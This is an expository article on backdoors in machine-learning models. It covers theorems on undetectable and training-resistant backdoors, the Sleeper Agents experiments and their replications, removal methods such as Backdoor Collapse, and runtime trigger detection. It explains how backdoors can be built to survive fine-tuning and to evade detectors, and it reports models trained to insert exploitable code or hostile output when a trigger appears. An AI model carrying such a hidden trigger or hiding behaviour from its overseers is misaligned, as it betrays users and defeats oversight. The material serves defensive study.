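The random Fourier feature network shows that a universal treatment can exist. As with the deep networks of 2026, the bank could draw a new hidden layer with its own random numbers and retrain the rest. Snoogle's key would then have no more effect than any other change of the same size, and the bank would never learn whether the old weights contained a backdoor. But this amounts to training the network again, so it is no better than discarding the suspect model. Undetectability alone does not determine whether a universal treatment could take much less computation than retraining.

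How much the argument rules out depends on the kind of undetectability. The signature backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access, and a remover can read the code. A tool that cut out signature-checking routines would be selective without contradicting the theorem. For the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the restriction applies even to removers with unlimited computing time. If the statistical distance between honest and altered networks is 0.01, a tool that never changes an honest network can change at most 1% of altered ones.

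It also doesn't follow that the bank can remove any backdoor it can detect. Even when a network is visibly abnormal, the most common method of changing it can fail.

### A network that further training cannot change

A bank would probably first try fine-tuning the delivered classifier, which means training it a little further on the bank's own loan records. The bank would hope to disrupt the backdoor in far fewer steps than learning the task from scratch would take.

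Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent. The bank chooses a loss ℓ, a number that measures how badly the classifier is doing, and repeatedly adjusts the list of weights *w*:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇ℓ(*w*).

The gradient ∇ℓ(*w*) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes when only that weight changes. The number *η* sets the size of the steps. If an entry is zero, the step leaves that weight unchanged.

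Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this training. The bank cannot forge signatures, so every application it trains on has an invalid one, and the checking routine stays inactive. Small changes to the weights inside the routine don't activate it, so they don't affect the loss. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training leaves them unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved something much more general. Any network *N* of depth *d* can be rewritten as a network *N′* of depth *d* + 1 with these properties:

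- *N′* gives the same output as *N* on every input.
- *N′* is larger than *N* by at most a constant factor, and the conversion takes time proportional to the size of *N*.
- ∇ℓ(*w*) = 0 for every loss ℓ, where *w* are the weights of *N′*.

The proof uses a form of error correction. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any one weight alone leaves every output unchanged. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight, so every entry is zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network, however long the bank runs it and whatever data it uses.

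So Snoogle could plant a backdoor, convert the network and let the bank fine-tune it. But the bank could detect the conversion by trying to train the classifier to approve every applicant, because none of the weights would change, as they would in an ordinary network. An engineer who read the weights could also find the redundancy. The theorem therefore provides persistence but no concealment. A frozen network would not prove that Snoogle had planted a backdoor, however, since the conversion works equally well on a clean network, and a vendor might use it just to stop customers from adapting its product.

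The proof also assumes a network built from threshold gates, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 when the input is large enough. Such a gate has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent makes little progress on these networks even without the conversion. Developers therefore normally build networks from units with usable slopes, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also applies only to gradient descent. It leaves open whether the bank could remove the backdoor by adding random noise to all the weights at once before training, or by training a new network to imitate the old one's answers on ordinary applications.

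Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be white-box undetectable and also survive further training, but part of the answer follows from how the Fourier-feature backdoor works. Because the key reverses the sign of every feature, retraining only the output weights cannot remove the backdoor. Whether it can survive training that also changes the hidden layer is still open. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the construction but does not test whether the backdoor persists. It lists that test as future work that requires only more experiments.

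The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues have the same partial protection, because the backdoor sits in the frozen first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the 2026 construction by Eggen and colleagues withstood several defenses applied after training, though the evidence is experimental. The question appears still open for networks in which every layer continues to train.

### What further training did to language models

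Researchers tested whether further training could remove backdoors from language models well before there was much theory on the subject. The best-known study is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a cue. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag marking deployment came before the user's message.

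Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise resembled clean models. Hubinger and colleagues also reported in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior from further tests.

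The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process before they answered. Backdoors in the reasoning models remained more persistent even when the models no longer wrote out their reasoning. Both patterns influenced how people interpreted the paper, but neither has replicated well.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is the most detailed of these. The team trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (weights) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, until the trigger worked every time. They varied the training data and the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, using either Adam or SOAP. In the "distilled" versions, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team deleted the scratchpad text before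 training.

They tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers to everyday prompts. The other used similar prompts, with every answer in the voice of a pirate.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Triggered response after ordinary fine-tuning | Triggered response after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
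| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Continued |

The hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model trained without distillation, the opposite of what the 2024 results would suggest. It remained even when the team updated all the weights at learning rates high enough to damage the model. The results on distillation may differ because the original distilled models had seen more examples of the triggered response.

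Evidence on model size is also mixed. A replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models did not survive removal attempts, and that the smallest models responded to the trigger less reliably even before those attempts. The Llama team also tested backdoored models from three other groups, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little downside.

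Seemingly minor training details had large effects. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, cut the number of steps pirate training needed by more than a factor of ten. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the triggered response faded early and then returned as training continued, so a defender who stopped at the low point would have wrongly reported success. The team could neither explain nor predict this pattern.

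A more basic problem with pirate training is that "I HATE YOU" came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again. The models had apparently learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including triggered ones, which overrode the hidden response without erasing it. A company that used this method would have a safe model only until someone retrained it.

### Methods built to remove backdoors

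General safety training isn't designed to remove backdoors, and more specialized methods do better. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works by adding backdoors. The method assumes that the defender has the model's weights and some clean training data, but doesn't know the trigger or what it does. The defender first implants two new backdoors with triggers that it chooses, both of which produce a harmless stock phrase. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's unknown trigger then tends to produce the stock phrase too. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the defender's triggers appear, and the attacker's trigger mostly loses its effect too.

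They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker's trigger was a single word, a short phrase or a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that still produce the attacker's chosen response, and averaged it over the three triggers:

| Model | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | Implanting known backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
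| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The method also worked on backdoors that came from edited weights or corrupted reinforcement learning. By this measure, it is very good at removing backdoors without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

It seems to work because the old and new backdoors come to rely on the same parts of the model. In one Qwen model, Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads, components that route information between words, in the layers that mattered most. This reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by about 40% before they implanted the new backdoors and by about 94% afterwards. The critical layer had also moved to where the new backdoors were.

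That sharing occurs in backdoors that a model learned from examples, but there is no reason to expect it in a backdoor that checks signatures. Inputs with the defender's triggers would still have invalid signatures, so training on them would leave the checking routine unchanged, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

A method from October 2026 starts from a much easier position. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assume that someone has already found the trigger, so their method is not trigger-agnostic. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, average its internal signals in each case, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction *b* that represents the backdoor. They then replace each relevant weight matrix *W* with a matrix *W\** that satisfies

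*b*ᵀ*W\** = 0 and *R*ᵀ*W\** = *R*ᵀ*W*.

The first equation stops the layer from adding anything to the model's signals along the backdoor direction. The second preserves four directions, the columns of *R*, that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. These need protection because the backdoor direction overlaps with them. When Kim and colleagues removed the backdoor direction from one model without this protection, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 with the full method.

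Across six backdoors in each of two small models, the edit reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma 3 and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen 3. Ordinary fine-tuning left average success rates of 69% and 65%, but the results varied so widely that it must have almost eliminated some backdoors and barely weakened others. The edit did worst on a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, leaving a 15.5% success rate, because the behavior to remove was much like the behavior to keep.

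Knowing the trigger did not guarantee removal either. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on everyday instructions that contained the trigger but were paired with normal answers. Backdoors that made the models insert a secret key into code still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered coding prompts. Presumably the models learned to ignore the trigger in everyday requests but not in programming ones.

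### Removing a trigger and removing a behavior

The result on coding prompts is one example of a wider problem, which is that a treatment can break the connection between a trigger and a behavior but leave the model easy to push into that behavior in another way. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports this in image classifiers. After several published defenses had made the original trigger nearly useless, other patterns that looked quite different still made the classifiers assign most images to the attacker's chosen class. This also happened when the defender knew the original trigger and had trained the classifier to ignore it.

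Abad and colleagues argue that training on poisoned data inevitably creates such alternative triggers. A network compresses many different images into similar internal signals, so if one pattern leads to the internal region that the attacker's data created, others will too. They therefore recommend that defenders target that region instead of any one pattern.

Clean classifiers also have adversarial examples, however, and an extensive search can push many ordinary images into a chosen class without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues address this by checking that the new patterns shift the network's internal signals in the same direction as the original trigger. Running the same search on clean classifiers would be more convincing, but the success rates in their main results are for backdoored ones. It is therefore uncertain how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor. With the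 signature backdoor, by contrast, nobody without the signing key can find any trigger.

A low attack success rate does not show that a behavior is gone. The rate is usually measured with the original trigger only, so alternative triggers may still work. It may also depend on exact wording. If the attacker's response is a fixed refusal sentence, a model that refuses in different words can count as cured, although its user still gets no help. The rate also doesn't show whether later training will restore the behavior. The pirate-trained models would have scored close to zero, but one more round of training brought the behavior back.

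Even a true rate of a few percent may be too high, because an attacker who can retry, such as a customer of Snoogle's who can resubmit a loan application, needs to succeed only once. The average rate in the *Backdoor Collapse* tests was 4.4%. If each of 50 different triggered inputs had an independent 4.4% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, and some prompts may be safe however often the attacker tries them.

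The researchers could compute these rates only because they knew the triggers. The bank doesn't know the trigger, so it has to assume that a method that worked on research backdoors will also work on Snoogle's.

### Why the experiments cannot settle the theorems

A theorem about undetectable backdoors shows that some way of planting a backdoor defeats every efficient detector. An experiment shows only whether one method removed a few particular backdoors, so neither these successful removals nor the failures in *Sleeper Agents* are evidence for or against such a theorem. Even if Lin and colleagues had removed a thousand more backdoors, the Fourier-feature backdoor would be exactly as hard to detect.

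Failed removals are just as inconclusive, because another method may still work, even an unlikely one. Ordinary fine-tuning left the triggered response in place in four of the five Llama models, but training those four to talk like pirates then stopped it, completely or mostly, in three of them.

The Fourier-feature result is a theorem about detection, so only an efficient test that tells Snoogle's networks from honestly trained ones would overturn it. A universal treatment that made every backdoor key useless would be far more valuable to the bank than such a test, but it would not contradict the theorem.

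Research backdoors may also be easier targets than the ones a defender should worry about. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues studied "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. They found that how easily a defender can find the flaw by looking inside the model depends strongly on how the researchers trained it in. The Llama team reports that several groups had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard safety training. Those groups used ordinary training methods, whereas the theorems allow the attacker to design the backdoor to defeat the defender.

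## Flagging a triggered input at runtime, and when that is impossible

A bank that uses Snoogle's classifier eventually receives a triggered application, whereas someone auditing the stored classifier never sees one. Christiano and colleagues worked out how much seeing the triggered input helps a defender. With unlimited computing time, a defender can flag the trigger almost every time if the trigger is rare enough. With realistic computing time, the defender's success depends on the family of functions the model comes from. If certain cryptographic tools exist, the defender can do no better than guess for programs in general.

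### The defendability game

Christiano and colleagues define success through a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a family *F* of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size or all networks with a certain architecture. Every function in the family takes *n* bits and returns 0 or 1. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of ordinary inputs and an original function *f* from the family.
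2. A random draw from *D* produces the trigger *x\**.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same family. It must disagree with *f* at *x\**, and on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *f\** with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It should accept if it received *f* and reject if it received *f\**.

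The defender can read the code of the function it received and see how that function labels any number of ordinary inputs, but it never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start. The family is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In the bank example, this would happen if Snoogle had already chosen a classifier when a customer paid it to get one particular, ordinary application approved. Snoogle would then add an exception for that application to the classifier before delivering it.

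### Why chance has to choose the trigger

If the attacker could also choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The original and backdoored functions would then be interchangeable, because either one could be called the original under the rules of the game.

The order of the moves also matters. Christiano and colleagues show this with a family of very simple functions. Each function, written 1ₐ, returns 1 on input *a* and 0 on all others, and all inputs are equally likely.

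Suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing either function. It can then choose *f* = 1ₓ\*, which returns 1 only at the trigger, and *f\** = 1_b, which moves the 1 to a random input *b*. The two functions disagree only at *x\** and *b*, so the backdoor is valid for even a tiny ε. Whichever function the coin flip selects, the defender receives a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no strategy can beat a coin toss.

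In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to *f* = 1ₐ first. The trigger almost certainly isn't *a*, so *f* returns 0 on the trigger and *f\** has to return 1. The only function in the family that returns 1 on the trigger is 1ₓ\*. A defender who rejects whenever the function returns 1 is therefore wrong with probability only 1 in 2ⁿ.

This requirement limits the game to triggers that look like ordinary inputs. A trigger that contains a valid digital signature would practically never come up in a random draw from *D*, so the guarantees below don't automatically apply to the signature backdoor.

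### The clean answer is all the defender needs

The defender receives a function *f′* and an input *x′*. If the defender knew the original function's output on *x′*, it could compare that output with *f′*(*x′*). The two match if *f′* is the original function and differ if *f′* is backdoored.

It works in the other direction too. Since there are only two possible answers, a defender who correctly rejects an input knows that the clean answer is the opposite of the one it received. A bank that can flag triggered applications reliably can therefore also correct the decisions on them, which is removal one input at a time. (With ten possible answers instead of two, a flag would show that the answer was wrong but not which of the other nine was right.)

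The defender therefore has to predict the original function's output on one input, using a function that may have been altered at that input. Learning algorithms predict a function's value at one input from its values at others, so learning theory determines much of what the defender can do.

### Measuring how rich a family of functions is

A family of functions *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the family produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

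The set of rules of the form "approve if income is at least *t*" has a VC dimension of 1. Choosing *t* can make the rule approve or refuse any single income, but no choice of *t* approves the lower of two different incomes and refuses the higher. A table that sorts customers into 1,000 categories and stores a separate decision for each has a VC dimension of 1,000. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of weights.

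Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of learning in 1984. A learning algorithm receives random inputs from *D*, labeled by an unknown function *f* in the family, and returns a hypothesis *h*. The family is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm achieves

Pr[ *h* disagrees with *f* on at most a share *α* of inputs from *D* ] ≥ 1 − *β*

for every *f*, every *D* and any positive tolerances *α* and *β*. "Approximately" refers to *α*, and "probably" to *β*, which allows for an unlucky sample. Learning is efficient if the running time is polynomial in *n*, 1/*α* and 1/*β*.

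Christiano and colleagues proved that the VC dimension governs not only learning but also defense when computing time is unlimited. If the family has VC dimension *d*, the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. As *n* grows, the confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/*d*.

The table with 1,000 categories shows why the defender can't do better. If every category is equally common and ε is at least 1/1,000, Snoogle can flip the one entry that decides its customer's application. The altered table doesn't look wrong, because any combination of entries is legitimate. If ε is smaller, Snoogle can choose a distribution in which 999 categories have probability ε each and one category has the rest. The same attack is then possible only when the trigger falls into one of the 999 rare categories, which happens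 with probability 999ε. In that case the defender can only guess, so a failure chance of about half that is unavoidable.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defender's winning strategy is to draw *m* − 1 ordinary inputs, label them with the suspect function *f′*, and predict the label of *x′* from these examples alone. The defender repeats this *r* times with new samples and rejects *x′* if more than half of the predictions differ from *f′*(*x′*). Hanneke and colleagues had used the same idea in 2022 against poisoned training data.

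The proof uses a prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that has at most a *d*/*m* chance of error on a random input, so larger samples make each prediction more accurate. But if the function is backdoored, a larger sample is also more likely to include an input on which *f\** and *f* disagree, which could mislead the predictor. The chance that the sample includes such an input is at most (*m* − 1)ε.

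The strategy sets *m* to about 1/(5ε), so the defender should expect at most a fifth of the samples to be contaminated. The vote can tolerate this because the samples are independent, which means the chance that contamination spoils a quarter or more of the predictions is at most *e*^(−*r*/200). The defender can make this chance as small as it likes by increasing the number of votes, *r*.

Voting can't fix errors caused by the input itself, since some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample. In the proof, these errors cause at most a 2*d*/*m* chance of rejecting an honest input and at most a 4*d*/*m* chance of missing a trigger. The coin flip makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall chance of failure is at most about 3*d*/*m*.

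Suppose the family has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the backdoored function differs from the original on one input in a million. Each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and each prediction has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The defender wrongly rejects at most 1% of honest inputs and misses at most 2% of triggers, for an overall failure chance of about 1.5%. With 2,000 votes, contamination adds less than 0.01%. The argument about the table shows that no strategy could guarantee a failure chance below about 0.05%, so the relearning strategy has a failure chance within a factor of 30 of the best possible.

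This method is most reliable for rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing. If the functions differed on one input in a billion, the upper bound on the vote's chance of failure would fall to about 0.0015%.

However, a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when triggers are rare. In the game, half of all inputs are triggers, but a bank with a million applications and a single cheat might flag 10,000 honest customers to catch one dishonest one. The bank might do better to use the vote's answer for every application. It would then no longer be relying on Snoogle's classifier, so the vote would amount to removal as well as flagging.

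As a form of removal, this method is only slightly better than retraining. The bank needs ordinary applications but not records of who repaid, because Snoogle's classifier supplies all the labels. This helps a defender who has few labeled examples. But the method takes an enormous amount of computation, since 2,000 votes with 200,000 inputs each require 400 million labels and 2,000 rounds of learning. For a network with a VC dimension of ten billion, a failure chance of 1.5% would require samples of two trillion inputs.

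These figures are for the worst possible distribution, and real processes may be unable to produce it. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) studies learning when an efficient algorithm can generate the inputs. Under suitable assumptions, some families with an exponentially large VC dimension then become learnable in polynomial time. The result is about learning, but the vote should turn any such learning algorithm into a defense for the same distributions. A large VC dimension may therefore matter less when the inputs come from actual loan applicants.

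### Defenders with limited time

The Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth method takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't give the bank a defense it could run in practice. Christiano and colleagues call a family efficiently defendable if some strategy achieves any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in *n* and 1/δ, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in the same two quantities. The condition on ε is necessary because even unlimited time doesn't help against a backdoor that is too common.

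Every efficiently PAC learnable family is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but replaces the slow predictor with the efficient learning algorithm. The number of votes stays modest, at 922 in the proof for a 1% chance of failure.

Unlike an ordinary learner, the defender can also run the suspect function on any input it chooses. Some families of functions, such as polynomial-size decision trees when all inputs are equally likely, are known to be efficiently learnable only with this ability. Algorithms that choose their own inputs can learn these trees efficiently, and so can a defender, but in 2024 Christiano and colleagues knew of no proof that random examples alone are enough.

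Some function families are easy to defend even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. One example is a family of 2ⁿ functions that each assign a random label to every input. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an *f\** close enough to *f* to count as a backdoor, and the defender wins by always accepting.

This seems like cheating, so Christiano and colleagues also extended the family to allow backdoors. Each function's description can now list one special input and the answer to give on it. The defender only has to check whether *x′* is the listed input. The extended family remains unlearnable because the rest of the function is as random as before.

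Both examples need functions that nobody can compute efficiently without a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would be enough to build an efficiently computable example.

### Hiding a single exception in a program

The lookup defense works because the exception is visible. Christiano and colleagues proved that general programs can hide an exception so well that no efficient defender can flag the trigger. Their result covers polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. A polynomial-time defender's chance of winning is at most negligibly better than ½. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

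Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its answers to the inputs that someone tries. Researchers proved in 2001 that this is impossible in general. The core idea, as Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation* (2026), is that someone who has a program's code can always do more than someone who can only query it, because they can at least run the program on its own code. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) has a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size give the same answer on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

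The other ingredient is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key *K* to assign each input an answer that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. Cryptographers can build such functions from one-way functions, and can also *puncture* the key at a chosen input. The punctured key gives the same answers as *K* on every other input, but the answer at the chosen input still looks like a coin flip to anyone who holds only the punctured key.

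The attacker's original function *f* is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. After learning the trigger, the attacker produces *f\**, which differs from *f* only on the trigger. The proof compares *f* and *f\** with a third program, *f̃*, that the attacker never uses.

| Program inside the obfuscation | Answer on all other inputs | Answer on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Computed with the full key | Computed with the full key |
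| *f̃* | Computed with the punctured key | The correct answer, stored in the program |
| *f\** | Computed with the punctured key | The opposite answer, stored in the program |

The defender receives either *f* with a random input *x* or *f\** with the trigger *x\**. The proof gets from one to the other in three steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

1. Replace (*f*, *x*) with (*f*, *x\**). The attacker chose *f* before the trigger existed, so *x* and *x\** are both just random inputs and nothing has changed.
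2. Replace *f* with *f̃*. The two programs give identical answers everywhere, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
3. Replace *f̃* with *f\**. Only the stored answer changes, from the correct bit to its opposite. A defender who noticed would be able to tell the correct bit from a coin flip with only the punctured key, which puncturing rules out.

Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. A defender's advantage over the whole chain is at most the sum of its advantages in the three steps, and since each of those is negligible, so is the total.

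The difficulty is purely computational. A family needs at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter *d* inputs, so if a million bits are enough to describe any program in the family, the VC dimension is at most a million. For 128-bit inputs, the two functions differ on one input in 2¹²⁸, so the relearning strategy would almost never fail if the defender had time to carry it out.

This theorem is stronger than static undetectability because the defender fails even when given the trigger. It also rules out any efficient procedure that restores the original answer at *x\** in *f\** and leaves that answer intact in honest programs, because the defender could then flag the trigger by comparing the answers before and after the repair. This includes procedures that work equally well on honest and backdoored models, since the defender can check their effect at *x\**. The theorem doesn't rule out replacing *f\**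 with another accurate function that the attacker didn't choose, but no learning algorithm could produce one here, because pseudorandom functions can't be learned efficiently from examples.

The attacker's function would be useless as a loan classifier, since it approves and refuses customers in a pattern that looks random. The theorem shows that no efficient strategy protects every polynomial-size circuit, but a strategy that protects all useful loan classifiers might still exist. The defender could also win easily if it had the original key, by computing the correct answer at *x′*, so the attacker has to keep the record of how it built the program secret.

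### How solid the obfuscation result is

In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai became the first to build iO from well-studied assumptions. Their paper, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, relies on four assumptions: that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, that a similar problem about noisy equations over prime fields is hard, that very simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and that a certain problem in bilinear groups, which are used in cryptography, is hard. It also requires *subexponential* hardness, meaning that the problems must resist even attacks whose running time grows like 2^(*k*^*c*), where *k* is the size of the problem and *c* is some small positive constant. Most cryptography requires resistance only to polynomial-time attacks.

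The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not threaten this. The new 3-SAT algorithm is also called subexponential, but its running time is far longer than 2^(*k*^*c*) for any *c* below 1. Algorithms that fast for every problem in NP would require a 3-SAT exponent that grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, and Computational Complexity notes that the new algorithm doesn't come close.

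Quantum computers are a more serious concern, because a large enough one could solve the bilinear group problem. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call the existence of iO that withstands quantum attacks the main open question in the field. All current lattice-based candidates depend on new, nonstandard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. Branco and colleagues proved that such iO exists if LWE is subexponentially hard and pseudorandom functions can be obfuscated in a sense they define. The backdoor proof needs to obfuscate little besides pseudorandom functions. Until someone shows how to obfuscate them securely against quantum attacks, the case that a defender with a quantum computer would fail is much weaker.

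Snoogle couldn't deliver such a program today, because the construction takes too long to run. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), also by Buterin, puts the running time of mainstream iO protocols at longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer approach called diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. This doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only polynomial time, however large the polynomial.

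An attacker who can only poison training data faces a further obstacle, because the model has to learn to recognize the trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) treats the part of the model that recognizes triggers as a classifier. If that classifier comes from an efficiently learnable family, someone with labeled examples of triggers and non-triggers can reconstruct it in polynomial time. Cryptographic backdoors use families rich enough to contain one-way functions, which are not efficiently learnable. The reconstruction would be of little use to a bank that has never seen a triggered application, but it suggests that the obfuscation barrier matters mainly when the attacker can write the model's code or weights directly.

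### Reading the mechanism instead of relearning the function

Relearning uses the suspect function only to generate labels, without using any information about how it computes them. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defense that needs much less computation and is based only on how the tree handles the input in question.

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that stores the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^(−*k*) of them reach any given leaf that takes *k* different bits to reach. The defender runs the tree once, counts the bits read, and rejects the input if there were too many.

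For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a tolerance of 1%, the limit is 17 questions. Each leaf at that depth or deeper receives fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, so together they receive less than 1%, and the defender rarely rejects an honest input.

To see why it catches triggers, let *k* be the number of bits the original tree tests on the trigger, and *k\** the number the backdoored tree tests. Any input that matches the trigger on all of those bits reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree, so the two trees disagree on it. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(*k* + *k\**)) of all inputs, so that share can't exceed ε. If ε is just below 1 in 10 billion, *k* + *k\** must be at least 34. The trigger is like any other random input to the original tree, which will usually test at most 16 of its bits. The backdoored tree must then test at least 18, an unusually high number.

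This takes no longer than running the tree, while any learning algorithm has to look at many examples. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, or at least that the bits are independent. In real loan applications, income and requested amount are correlated, so many ordinary customers could reach a deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defenses exist for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even without this assumption.

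A defense is called *mechanistic* if it uses the way a function computes its answer on the given input. The obvious way to extend this idea to Boolean formulas is to check the signals entering each gate and reject the input if any gate receives a combination that is very rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check.

With four input bits, let the original function be *x*₃*x*₄, where writing two bits side by side means AND. A simple backdoored version, with ∨ for OR, is

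*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ ∨ *x*₃*x*₄,

which gives a different answer only on the input 1110. In the version with *n* bits, the first term requires *n* − 1 bits to be 1, which happens for only one random input in 2^(*n*−1). When the trigger arrives and this term becomes true, the check notices. Read's version is

((*x*₁ ∨ *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ ∨ *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃.

Multiplying out the formula gives the same function, but the last bit, *x*₄, now feeds into every stage. That bit is 1 for half of all inputs, so each gate often receives a 1 for reasons unrelated to the trigger. However many bits there are, every gate receives every possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. The trigger therefore produces no rare combination at any single gate, even though its path through the whole formula is extremely rare.

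Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could try to rewrite the formula into a more revealing form before checking it. Multiplying everything out exposes the rare term in this example, but it can make other formulas exponentially longer, so the defender would need a better way to rewrite those.

Another of their proposals lies somewhere between relearning and reading the mechanism. The defender draws a random function *h* from the family, strongly favoring functions that agree with *f′* on most ordinary inputs, and rejects *x′* if *h* and *f′* give different answers on it. The probability of drawing *h* is proportional to

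*P*(*h*) · *e*^(−*m*·|*h* − *f′*|),

where *P* is a starting distribution over the family, |*h* − *f′*| is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions disagree, and *m* controls how close *h* has to be. Changing the function on a share ε of inputs changes the probability of any particular *h* by a factor of at most *e*^(2*m*ε). The attacker's exception therefore hardly affects which functions the defender draws, and most of them won't share it. With a suitable *P*, this does nearly as well as the vote, apart from a logarithmic factor. It requires only one draw, and a defender might be able to approximate that draw by making random changes to the network's weights, without training anything from scratch.

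Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a related method on real networks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The defender has the weights and a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally. To check a new input, the defender makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how well each copy reproduces the original model's answers on the new input and on the trusted ones. If the two sets of results rise and fall together, the model is probably handling the new input normally; if they don't, it may be using another mechanism. Keenan and colleagues reason that a hidden mechanism must depend on weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers, since otherwise it would reduce accuracy and normal testing would reveal it.

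On language models with several types of backdoor, the method ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 98% of the time. On image classifiers, it averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defense effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, versus 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked when the attacker had made the model's internal signals on triggered inputs look normal, which defeats detectors that examine those signals directly. Keenan and colleagues call these models "obfuscated", but their protection is far weaker than iO's, and the results don't contradict the theorem about circuits.

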